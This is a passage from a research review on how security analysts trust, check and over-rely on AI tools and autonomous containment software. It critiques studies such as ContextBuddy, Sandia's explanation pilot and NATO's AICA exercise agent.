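| Logistic regression, raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, cost-based display | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, raw confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
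| Random forest, cost-based display | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost-based display reduces the total cost by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, compared with the label alone. Much of this improvement probably comes from the lower threshold. Escalating more alerts catches more attacks, and the cost formula gives each extra attack caught ten times the weight of a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir did not try the 9% threshold on uncalibrated scores, so their results don't show how much calibration added. The table also leaves out the simplest alternative, an analyst who escalates everything.

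The paper concludes that raw confidence scores lead to more missed attacks. The results clearly support this for logistic regression, but for the random forest, missed attacks rose by only 109 and the total cost fell slightly.

The uncertainty marker had no effect on the simulated decisions. With the marker, the analyst is supposed to escalate highly uncertain alerts even if they fall below the threshold, but an alert counts as highly uncertain only when its score is between 45% and 55%. Those scores are far above the 9% threshold, so the analyst would escalate these alerts anyway. The marker would be more useful if it flagged scores close to the threshold, where a small error could change the decision.

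Chowdhury and Tanvir used only simulated analysts and left a study with 25 graduate-level participants and 15 practitioners to future work. The simulated analysts always follow the recommendation, but a real analyst might ignore it and close an alert scored at 9% because 9% sounds low. The rule would also need different costs before software could use it for containment, because each of the random forest's 18,007 false alarms would become a wrong isolation.

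### ContextBuddy and the choice of evidence

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) changed which evidence people saw rather than how a verdict was presented. Their assistant, ContextBuddy, learns which groups of data, such as packet counts or message contents, past analysts consulted for similar alerts, then suggests the most relevant groups for a new alert.

Singh and colleagues had no suitable records from real analysts, so they trained reinforcement-learning programs to act as analysts. The programs requested data and classified network events, and ContextBuddy learned to imitate their requests. In the simulated test, the programs worked with ContextBuddy on new alerts and changed an answer only if the extra data made them more confident. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of attacks caught, improved by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on another.

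In about 15 cases, a program changed a correct answer to a wrong one because its confidence had risen. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts need explanations to help them decide when to ignore ContextBuddy. The simulation couldn't test such explanations, because the programs responded only to confidence.

A second test involved 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. They sorted alerts into six classes using SHAP scores for and against each class. ContextBuddy didn't recommend an answer. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions. In each set of four, the underlying classifier had raised one false alarm and missed one attack.

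| Measure | All data | ContextBuddy's selection | Selection, with the option to see all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Mental load (1–7) | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.88 |
| Correct when the classifier raised a false alarm | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Correct when the classifier missed an attack | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |

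In Rajhans's experiment, accuracy and trust rose together. With ContextBuddy's selection, people were faster and much more accurate, but their trust did not increase. A designer choosing between the ContextBuddy versions by trust score would have picked the one with all the data, even though people made more mistakes with it.

Singh and colleagues come closest to measuring over-reliance with the false alarms. None of the 13 participants classified the false alarm correctly when shown all the data, but 7 did when shown ContextBuddy's selection. Some may have followed better evidence rather than become better at spotting bad evidence, because the selection by itself led to the correct class for one of the three false alarms in the study.

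The poor result for the third condition is hard to interpret because that condition always came last, when participants were more tired, and always used the same four alerts, which may have been harder. Participants also said that the full data and the selection sometimes pointed to different answers, and they didn't know which to believe. An experienced analyst might be able to resolve such a conflict, and Singh and colleagues plan to test ContextBuddy with professionals.

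Showing only the selection avoids this confusion but prevents people from checking what ContextBuddy left out. Participants classified each alert separately, so the omitted data could affect only the answer for that alert. An analyst who reviews a containment also has to look for other compromised machines, and the only sign of one might be in data that ContextBuddy filtered out as irrelevant to the original alert.

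## An experiment that varied both autonomy and explanation

In the experiments on alert dashboards, the software gave advice but never acted. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels in human-AI teams* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), people worked with an AI teammate that carried out commands itself. The experiment varied how independently the teammate acted and how much it explained. Trust differed slightly with the amount of explanation, but the published numbers leave some doubt about which version people trusted more.

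### Setting up a network with a supposed AI

Forty-four people set up a simulated network with a supposed AI teammate played by a researcher. Designers use this approach, called the Wizard of Oz method, to test an idea before building the software. The teammate either asked permission before acting or only announced its actions. It also either explained its commands or only reported when it started and finished.

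Security products also differ in autonomy and explanation. In confirmation mode, Darktrace needs an analyst's approval before acting, while Defender acts first and informs the analyst afterwards. Defender's Action center also resembles the experiment's version with less explanation, because it logs what Defender did but very little about why.

| Average rating (1–5) | More explanation | Less explanation | p-value |
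|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1.77 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Perceived competence | 1.67 | 1.84 | 0.02 |

Autonomy had no significant effect on either rating. Participants' understanding did not differ significantly. About six participants (14%) asked for more explanation.

A p-value of 0.04 means that a difference at least this large would appear 4% of the time if explanation had no effect. That is fairly weak evidence here, because three ratings and two factors give six comparisons. If neither factor had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The result for autonomy is also inconclusive, since a study of 44 people could easily miss a modest effect.

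Explaining the commands changed people's trust in the teammate without measurably helping them understand it, which is a little surprising. Perhaps the participants already knew what the commands did, or perhaps they reacted to the extra messages rather than to their content.

### Which way the scale runs

The stated scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On that scale, people trusted the teammate less when it explained more, which is how Hauptman and colleagues interpret the result. But both averages are below 2, so participants apparently disagreed that either version was trustworthy or competent. Such low ratings are odd, because the researchers never tested the teammate making a mistake.

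One possible reason is that the answers were coded in reverse, with 1 for the most favourable answer. Subtracting each average from 6 shows how much this would change the results.

| | More explanation | Less explanation | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, scale as stated | 1.77 | 1.96 | Low trust, slightly lower with more explanation |
| Trust, scale reversed | 4.23 | 4.04 | High trust, slightly higher with more explanation |

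This kind of slip is easy to make with trust questionnaires. The one Singh and colleagues used to evaluate ContextBuddy has ten statements rated from 1 to 7, five negative, such as "The AI is deceptive", and five positive, such as "The AI is reliable". Somebody who trusts the AI completely would answer 1 to the negative statements and 7 to the positive ones. Unless the researchers reverse the negative answers before averaging, that person's average is 4, the same as for somebody who distrusts the AI completely.

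Hauptman's later work doesn't resolve the doubt. In *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), she writes that overly detailed or frequent explanations can reduce trust, but she credits a different study by her group and cites the 2024 paper on other points, such as how an AI should communicate. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues argue that a lack of explanation degrades trust, which fits the reversed scale better.

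It seems quite plausible that the scale was reversed, but only the exact statements and the participants' individual answers could confirm it. Without them, the experiment is poor evidence that explanations either lower or raise trust. Either way, the difference is small, at 0.19 on a scale that spans 4 points.

### No attack and no mistakes

The experiment's task was to configure a network rather than defend one. People can usually detect a wrong configuration command by testing whether the machines connect. A wrong decision to isolate a laptop is harder to detect, because the laptop stops communicating whether or not it was compromised. The task also involved no attacker to stop and no employee who would lose a morning's work because of a mistake.

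Participants never saw the teammate take a wrong action, so nobody can calculate how often they would have accepted one, which is the over-reliance rate. Full trust in such a teammate would have been appropriate, so whichever version earned more trust came closer to the right level. If the teammate had made mistakes, the more trusted version might have been more dangerous.

The experiment found no clear effect of autonomy on trust, but that shouldn't reassure anyone about autonomous response either, because people can lose track of an AI's actions and their consequences and still give the same answers on a trust questionnaire. Hauptman (2025) cites research showing that people do lose track as an AI acts more independently, which makes its errors harder to catch.

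### Explanations for people with security knowledge

*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with a task closer to containment. In it, 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge worked with an AI to block malicious internet domains, and only some of them received explanations.

The explanations did not raise trust, and people with domain knowledge reported lower trust after using them. Participants' comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's decision boundary made some cases look more ambiguous. For instance, an analyst who judges a domain name by its age might lose confidence in an AI that gives most weight to its length.

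The explanations lowered trust but did not improve performance or make the task feel more demanding. Lower trust can improve results when an explanation reveals poor criteria, because a knowledgeable person should then overrule more of the AI's mistakes. The participants may have changed their opinion of the AI without getting better at spotting its errors.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* similarly reports that falls in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching changes in reliance. A fall of 0.19 in the 2024 experiment's trust rating therefore would not show that people were more willing to overrule the teammate, even if the scale ran as stated.

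### What, how and when to explain

Hauptman and colleagues also ran design sessions in which 12 participants worked out what an AI teammate should explain, how, and when. The content and timing of the explanations people wanted depended on what the team needed to know.

This principle suits a SOC well because a containment action affects people with different jobs. If Defender disables an account, the analyst on the case needs the evidence, but the help desk only needs to know that Defender did it and whom to call. In the incident Enriquez described, analysts mistook Defender's restrictions for an attacker's work. A short message to the right people might have prevented the emergency.

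Participants wanted the AI to communicate through the team's existing channels. Hauptman (2025) reports that they expected separate, asynchronous updates to add to the mental load of demanding jobs and to make the AI seem like just another tool. A SOC that coordinates in a chat channel might therefore have the AI post each containment there, with a link to the evidence. These messages would have to be short, because AI can shift the burden on analysts "from alerts to explanations", as the University at Buffalo School of Management puts it.

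Hauptman also suggests giving an AI a visible presence in the team's workspace, such as a dedicated interface, to improve how people perceive its alerts and act on them. This could easily undermine appropriate trust, because a friendlier presence would make analysts more willing to accept wrong alerts as well as correct ones, unless it also made the evidence easier to check.

Analysts can also come to depend on a tool before they fully trust it. In the SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, three analysts asked when the AI assistant would be available again after maintenance. One of them had also said that, to trust it more, they "would need to see the pathway" to its conclusions. The researchers don't treat such comments as a measure of adoption, but this analyst evidently wanted the assistant back even though they didn't have everything they needed to trust it.

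An accurate report of what the software is doing may not be enough. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested an agent that showed its human teammate which subtask it had chosen. This agent resembles the version in Hauptman and colleagues' experiment that only reported starting and finishing. Participants wanted an agent that committed to a plan and responded to them. One complained that coordination was impossible, because the agent could only guess what they wanted and they couldn't tell it to act differently.

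The agent in that study had no model of the person's intentions, and explaining its behaviour could not have given it one. A similar problem could arise after a cyber-defence system isolates a laptop. The message "Device isolated" is accurate, but an analyst who plans to release the laptop also needs to know whether the system will take the release into account or isolate the laptop again five minutes later.

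### Autonomy at different stages of an incident

The same team had already studied how much autonomy people would give an AI during incident response. For *Adapt and Overcome* (2023), 103 participants completed a survey with ten short scenarios about an AI teammate's level of autonomy. The researchers then interviewed 22 of them.

They concluded that a team could set the AI's autonomy for each stage of its work cycle, based on how formal the procedures are and how predictable the tasks are. Hauptman (2025) adds from this study that AI teammates are well suited to applying predefined actions strictly. Blocking an address on an agreed list would be a good candidate for autonomy, but working out how an attacker first got in would not.

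Containment is harder to classify. The procedure for isolating a machine hardly varies, but it can be difficult to judge whether an attacker controls it. The consequences of isolation vary too, which is why the experts in Roch and colleagues' 2024 interviews also considered urgency and whether the action was reversible. A rule based only on how predictable the procedure is might let software isolate a hospital's drug-order server as freely as an accountant's laptop.

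Hauptman also reports from the 2023 study that an AI can increase workload and stress if it needs too much oversight or acts unexpectedly. A system that changed its autonomy from one stage to the next would make fewer requests for permission but could surprise people more often. It would have to show its current level of autonomy, or an analyst might wait for a request that never comes. Mohsin and colleagues suggest a slower change, with autonomy growing as the AI proves reliable.

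The survey measured what people thought they would want. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the wider field, notes that research on autonomy levels often relies on hypothetical questionnaires, which may not capture decisions made in real time. For example, someone who asks for a veto in a survey may approve every action when working late at night.

### When an explanation can still change the outcome

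Software that acts in several steps can explain itself at several points. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists explanations during planning, between planning and execution, after some or all of the actions, and at the end of the sequence. The timing matters because the user has different options at each point. For containment, those options might look like this.

| Time of explanation | What the analyst can still do | Main difficulty |
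|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | Change the settings or exempt a machine | The real case may not resemble the examples |
| Between decision and action | Veto the containment | Waiting gives the attacker time |
| After each action | Reverse it, or prevent the next one | Repeated interruptions during an attack |
| After the whole response | Uphold, extend or reverse any part of it | Later actions may have followed from an early mistake |

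In the QNET incident, an analyst who received an explanation at the moment of the decision would have had 26 seconds to read it, check it and object before the isolation was complete. Participants in Rajhans's experiment took about 20 seconds just to classify a simulated alert.

The software could wait longer, but the delay is worthwhile only if

p × D < (1 − p) × v × W

where p is the probability of a real attack, D is the extra harm the attacker does during the delay, v is the share of wrong containments that the analyst would veto, and W is the harm each of those would otherwise have done. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time and the analyst catches 80% of its mistakes, as Omar did. For the laptop, with W at £500, the delay has to cost less than about £4 in extra harm from an attack. For the drug-order server, with W at £300,000, the limit is about £2,400. Both limits would be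 lower if the analyst also vetoed some correct containments. Explaining before acting therefore makes much more sense for the server.

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) deals with an agent that acts alone while a person watches and can stop it. Explaining every state in real time may not be feasible if the person has to decide immediately. The paper instead proposes showing the person selected examples of the agent's behaviour from simulated runs, so that they understand its general strategy. A vendor could do the same for a SOC before switching on autonomous response. The examples should include wrong containments, because in some earlier experiments, knowing when an AI makes mistakes helped people work with it.

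Examples can't replace an explanation of the particular case, though, and for that explanation, when the software records its reasons matters as much as when it shows them. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that timing should fit both the phase of the task and the user's available attention. For an overnight isolation, that probably means showing the explanation when an analyst opens the case in the morning. But the software should save the evidence and its reasons when it acts, because reasons written in the morning may be only a plausible reconstruction.

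The same paper proposes adjusting the timing, length and detail of explanations to the user's inferred trust. A design that shortened explanations for trusting users would give the least evidence to those most likely to accept the system's mistakes.

### How trust changes during an investigation

A single trust rating also misses how people's behaviour changes as they work. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants sort a series of alerts in a simulated SOC with help from an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. The alerts included clear attacks, harmless events, borderline cases and deliberately misleading ones. The researchers logged each decision, how long it took and whether the participant followed the tool's recommendation, and periodically asked participants to explain their reasoning.

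The study describes two main patterns. Some participants relied on the tool more and more, deciding faster and checking less, and later called their decisions "obvious". Others became sceptical after a misleading recommendation early in the session, kept checking by hand, and often overruled the tool even when it was right. Both patterns tended to last once formed, although a serious failure was more likely to change them than a gradual improvement in accuracy.

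If a tool's reliability stays the same, the order of its successes and failures shouldn't affect how much an analyst ends up trusting it. For example, an analyst might start with trust equivalent to having seen nine correct recommendations and one wrong one, or 90%. An immediate error lowers that trust to 9 out of 11, or 82%, and 20 correct recommendations then raise it to 29 out of 31, or 94%. If the 20 correct recommendations come before the error, trust still ends at 94%. Participants who stayed sceptical after an early error gave it more weight than it has in this calculation.

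However, the study is weak evidence that early errors cause lasting scepticism. All participants saw the same alerts and the same tool behaviour in the same order, so an early misleading recommendation came early for everyone. Participants probably differed in whether they noticed it. The sceptics may have been more careful or knowledgeable, and would have kept checking anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to see the error early or late.

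Malamas and Koutras also found that participants accepted recommendations more readily when they were worded assertively rather than hedged. Several said the tool's tone was one reason they accepted its advice, and confident wording sometimes persuaded even sceptics. Cautious wording didn't always help, because participants who already distrusted the tool took it as confirmation that they were right to. Participants moved towards accepting recommendations automatically sooner when high-confidence recommendations were frequent, while more varied confidence seemed to encourage more careful decisions.

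These findings matter for incident reports written by language models, which can make a conclusion with 60% confidence sound certain. The size of the effect is unknown because Malamas and Koutras report neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. Some participants were not professional analysts.

If first impressions do last, the habits that a SOC's analysts form during a product's weeks in confirmation mode could persist for a long time. After a run of good proposals, they might start approving them without reading, just before the software starts to act alone. The SOC could include a few proposals it knows are wrong, much as Bono did with the phishing emails, and count how many the analysts reject.

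## Two field tests: Sandia's operations staff and a NATO exercise

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, added an explanation display to a security team's existing software, and the analysts mostly left it closed. Participants in an experiment usually read the explanation because it is part of the task, but analysts in a working SOC don't have to open it. In an experiment at a NATO exercise, half of the teams had an autonomous defence agent. Both settings were more realistic than a simulated dashboard, but neither study measured how often people caught the software's mistakes.

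### The explanation display at Sandia

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, studied eleven analysts who took weekly turns as the main incident handler. The analysts decided whether each alert needed more work or whether automated systems had already dealt with the threat adequately, and they promoted alerts that needed deeper investigation to "events". Because they had to judge the automated response, their task was a little closer to reviewing a containment than the tasks in most experiments.

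The alerts came from a classifier that labelled files, such as PDFs, as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new display used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, to list the ten features that contributed most to the label. It showed features that favoured "malicious" as red bars and those that favoured "benign" as green bars.

The label appeared in the incident tracking system, where analysts did most of this work. To see the explanation, they had to switch to a separate scanning program and expand a menu. The researchers held a one-day training session to show people where to find it, but not everyone could attend.

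Software recorded which parts of the display analysts clicked or hovered over, who viewed each alert and when, and whether anyone promoted it. The researchers collected these logs for 36 days before they introduced the new display and 43 days after. Analysts already had access to an older explanation display in the first period, so the study compares two displays and can't show what happens without any explanation.

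### What the logs recorded

The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts over the two periods, and analysts promoted 17 of them. Nyre-Yu and colleagues analysed only those 17.

| | Older display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events where someone opened the explanation | 2 (22%) | 2 (25%) |
| Analyst agreed with the classifier | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| Average time open, where someone opened the explanation | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

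The classifier was uncertain about the eighth event in the second period, so there was no verdict to agree with. The times mean very little, because the average of 724 minutes comes from one event that was open for 52 minutes and another for almost a day, and an event can stay open while nobody is working on it.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues write that the explanation tools did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. However, their results show whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether either was right. The only disagreement concerned a file that the classifier had labelled benign. Nobody had opened the explanation, and it was too early to know who was right because the investigation was still running. The logs therefore provide no evidence that accuracy improved, but they don't establish that it stayed the same.

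Promotion doesn't mean an alert was a real attack either. The classifier had labelled 11 of the 17 promoted files benign, and the analysts agreed on 10 of them.

The researchers also sent the eleven analysts a 16-item questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, but only one person completed it, which is too few to show that the tools increased trust. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, nevertheless describes the tools in its abstract as "increasing trust". By 2022 the researchers had changed this to say that the tools were "intended to" increase trust.

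### Why analysts left the explanation closed

Morris (2022) calls the deployment "a failure due to lack of use" in slides on the pilot, *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*. The display's location was part of the reason, and some analysts said they hadn't used the display because they had missed the training.

The researchers also concluded that they had been wrong to assume that understanding the classifier's reasoning would help analysts sort alerts. The classifier was only one of several detectors, which often gave conflicting results, and the analysts could examine the file itself. If two detectors give different results for an invoice, an analyst will probably learn more by opening it safely than by finding out why one of them flagged it.

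Analysts also seemed to trust the classifier already. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants, most of whom were not security analysts, often agreed with the model whatever the explanation contained. Showing them more features made no significant difference.

The display gave no confidence score, and some feature names, such as "pdf text keyword view", were hard to interpret without knowing how the model worked. It also didn't show which part of the PDF had produced a feature's value, so an analyst who wanted to check the explanation still had to go back to the file.

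The researchers learned about many of these gaps from interviews with three people who maintained the classifier. These maintainers had more use for explanations than the analysts did, because their job included finding the model's errors and choosing new examples to train it on. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, even though the analysts tended to agree with the model. If an analyst accepts a wrong label and the maintainer treats that decision as correct, the next version of the model may learn the mistake.

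*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2024) also reports challenges from adding explanations to a tool for cybersecurity analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so Sandia's experience may be fairly common.

### What a pilot of this size can establish

The pilot is good evidence that this team rarely opened this display where the researchers had put it. The logs record what people did, which is more reliable than asking them. Finding the problem with eleven users is also much cheaper than finding it after a full deployment.

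The pilot can't show that explanations are useless to analysts. Even its comparison of how often people opened the two displays is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the change from 2 in 9 to 2 in 8 runs from a fall of about 34 percentage points to a rise of about 40.

A test of accuracy would need far more data. Suppose analysts judge 80% of promoted events correctly and a better display would raise that to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the researchers would need about 200 events in each period. At the pilot's rate of one promoted event every four or five days, each period would last about two and a half years, even if analysts opened every explanation.

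The analysis also left out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted. The 17 events therefore exclude any case where an explanation correctly convinced an analyst that a file was harmless, or where a misleading explanation led an analyst to dismiss an attack.

### The agent at NATO's exercise

About 1,000 people practised defending networks in the 2022 Cyber Coalition, an annual NATO exercise. One of its three experiments was meant to assess whether an AI-supported tool could help detect threats and protect networks "in a quicker, automated way", according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s flagship cyber defence exercise kicks off in Estonia* (2022).

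*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes how six teams each defended a network and monitored the simulated power grid that supported it, while trying to stop the other teams from doing the same. The researchers gave three randomly chosen teams a prototype called the Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent (AICA). The agent's developer, Argonne National Laboratory in the US, adds that the teams worked remotely from several countries and had not seen the scenario or the networks beforehand. If the power failed for more than ten minutes, critical systems at an imaginary military base could go offline.

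Despite its name, the agent seems to have worked largely as an adviser. Argonne says the agent collected data, learned about its environment and advised users on next steps. It also built a knowledge graph that linked attack patterns, network traffic and the systems under attack. Blakely told Argonne that "we were able to see the network as AICA sees it", though it is unclear whether by "we" he meant the exercise teams or the researchers. The prototype may also have taken some actions itself, since Blakely and colleagues list its automated responses and its interactions with operators among the things that need improvement.

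The researchers evaluated the agent using the teams' own reports and the systems' total uptime. All six teams kept their power grids online, so that result doesn't distinguish the teams with the agent from those without it. Other systems may have stayed up longer in one group than in the other, but Blakely and colleagues don't claim a gain in uptime in their abstract.

Argonne has since extended the work into a project called Descartes, which it says makes human defenders more effective. Argonne mentions positive feedback from NATO's command, apparently as a reason for running the experiment rather than a result of it.

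Random assignment is the main strength of the design, because it prevents the most capable or enthusiastic teams from choosing the agent. But there are only 20 ways to pick three teams out of six. Even if the three teams with the agent had all finished ahead of the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, or one time in 10 if the opposite result would also have counted.

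The teams' results also depended on each other. An agent that saved its team time on defence could have freed people to attack, which would lower the other teams' uptime without improving its own team's defence. If two of the strongest attackers happened to concentrate on the same opponent, that team could do badly with or without the agent.

The design cannot separate the effect of the agent from the effect of its explanations, because one group had the agent with everything it displayed and the other had no agent. Better results in the first group could have come from the agent's detection, its advice, its graph, or any actions it took. Testing the explanations separately would have required a third group with the same agent but without the graph or any reasons for its advice. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would also have had to know when the agent was wrong and record what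 the team did each time.

The teams knew whether they had the agent, which makes their own reports harder to interpret. A team might praise the agent because it was new and interesting, or blame it for the time the team spent learning to use it.

### Logs of how analysts use AI assistants

More recent field studies follow analysts for months. Ndichu and colleagues summarise a log study by Singh and colleagues (separate from the ContextBuddy paper) of 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help with commands (31% of queries) and writing or editing text (22%). One-off exchanges made up 41% of their conversations, although some analysts became regular users. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* adds that they used the model to interpret technical data and kept the decisions for themselves. These analysts were asking for explanations of logs and commands,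 so the study provides little evidence about whether they would accept a system's explanation of its own action.

The same paper also describes an assistant that its researchers built in a university SOC. In the last four of their 14 months of fieldwork, they offered it to some of the more experienced analysts, who could choose to use it on real tickets. It looked up suspicious addresses, found the device and its owner, and drafted a report. In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused the assistant's output in the report that closed the ticket.

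This result is very different from Sandia's, and the researchers attribute it mainly to how easily analysts could verify the output. The assistant presented its evidence in the form an analyst would have produced by hand. After feedback during the deployment, the researchers added screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted. Analysts could also edit the instructions that set the order of its work and the layout of its reports. Sandia's display explained how a model had reached its verdict, whereas this assistant supplied facts about the case, which an analyst needs whether or not the verdict is right.

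A high rate of reuse doesn't show that analysts relied on the assistant appropriately, though. An analyst who reused every report would repeat all the assistant's mistakes, just as Ruth upheld every wrong containment. The researchers also found that the more analysts shaped the assistant's behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting it. These analysts might have learned what it does well, or they might trust a report more when it follows their own layout.

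The researchers estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. People who save a lot of time are likely to become heavy users, so others might save less. The assistant could only read data, so a failed run wasted some time but changed nothing on the network. Analysts could therefore experiment with it more safely than with software that isolates machines.

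Errors remain a concern even when people find such tools helpful. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites work by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a language model often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts and the model produced together were more readable and took less effort. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners who had already used language models, identified 15 uses for the models, and derived requirements for using them safely in a SOC. Interviews can't measure how often analysts accept a model's mistakes.

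### Upholding or reversing a completed containment

Neither these studies nor the laboratory experiments described earlier measured whether analysts correctly uphold or reverse a containment that software has already carried out, though a few came close.

*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024) let people defend a network in a scenario adapted from the CAGE Challenges. A model of human decision-making defended the same network and made choices similar to theirs. The game could be a convenient place to test oversight, but this experiment did not, because the people and the model defended separately.

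| Work | Had the software already acted? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues' port trial | Yes, in its later stages | How many wrong blocks analysts caught or let stand |
| Enriquez's account of a real incident | Yes | A wrong containment, and more than one case |
| Bono's phishing trial | No, it gave verdicts on emails | A containment to uphold or reverse |
| *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* | No, each defender worked alone | Anyone reviewing another defender's action |

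Vendors may already have some of the necessary data, since their software logs every release, but the logs don't show whether each containment was right. A field study would need an investigator to examine a random sample of the contained machines without knowing what the software or the analyst had decided. If the investigator examined only the machines that analysts had released, the study would miss every wrong containment that analysts upheld.

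To estimate the over-reliance rate to within 10 percentage points, the study would also need about 100 wrong containments, which means about 10,000 containments in total if the software is right 99% of the time. Planting errors would be quicker, but the SOC couldn't just add false entries to a log, because an analyst might phone the laptop's owner and learn that it was never isolated. The SOC would have to isolate real machines, perhaps spare laptops that volunteers had used for ordinary work. It would then know that each of these containments was wrong and could count how many its analysts reversed.

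### Why field and laboratory results may differ

An explanation can't help an analyst who doesn't open it. In Rajhans's dashboard experiment, accuracy was 17 percentage points higher with the best explanation format than with the worst. If analysts opened explanations for only 4 events in 17, as at Sandia, and the benefit were the same each time, the average gain would be about 4 points. The gain could be larger if they opened explanations mainly for difficult cases, or close to zero if they opened them only after making up their minds.

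Busy analysts are less likely to open explanations, because they have a queue to clear and time spent on one alert delays the next. The questionnaire at Sandia drew only one reply, which suggests how little time analysts there had for anything outside their main task. Participants in a laboratory study can read an explanation without delaying other work that matters to them.

Experimenters also control what else participants can consult. If a dashboard shows only a verdict and an explanation, participants have to get any useful information from those two. Sandia's analysts also had the file, other detectors, their colleagues and views of the data that developers had designed around their feedback. An explanation that helps in an experiment may therefore add nothing to what analysts already have. An explanation can also be more useful at work than in an experiment, because an analyst who knows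 that the finance team changed its payroll service last week may spot a mistake that no laboratory participant could.

The mix of cases also differs, since experiments usually include many more attacks and mistakes. Sandia's analysts promoted only 0.6% of the classifier's alerts, and most of those turned out to involve files they considered harmless. After hundreds of such alerts, an analyst may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too, and so may not look for evidence of an attack. But the attacks that did reach Sandia's analysts were harder to recognise than average, because automated defences had already stopped the obvious malware.

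Finally, an experimenter knows the correct answers from the start, whereas a SOC may wait weeks for them. One of Sandia's 17 events stayed open for 21 days. By the time an investigation ends, a different analyst may be on duty, and the analyst who made the first decision may never get the kind of feedback that helped Li and Steyvers's participants correct their trust. The final answer may also depend on the software's verdict, if the person who settles the case has seen that verdict and has no better evidence.
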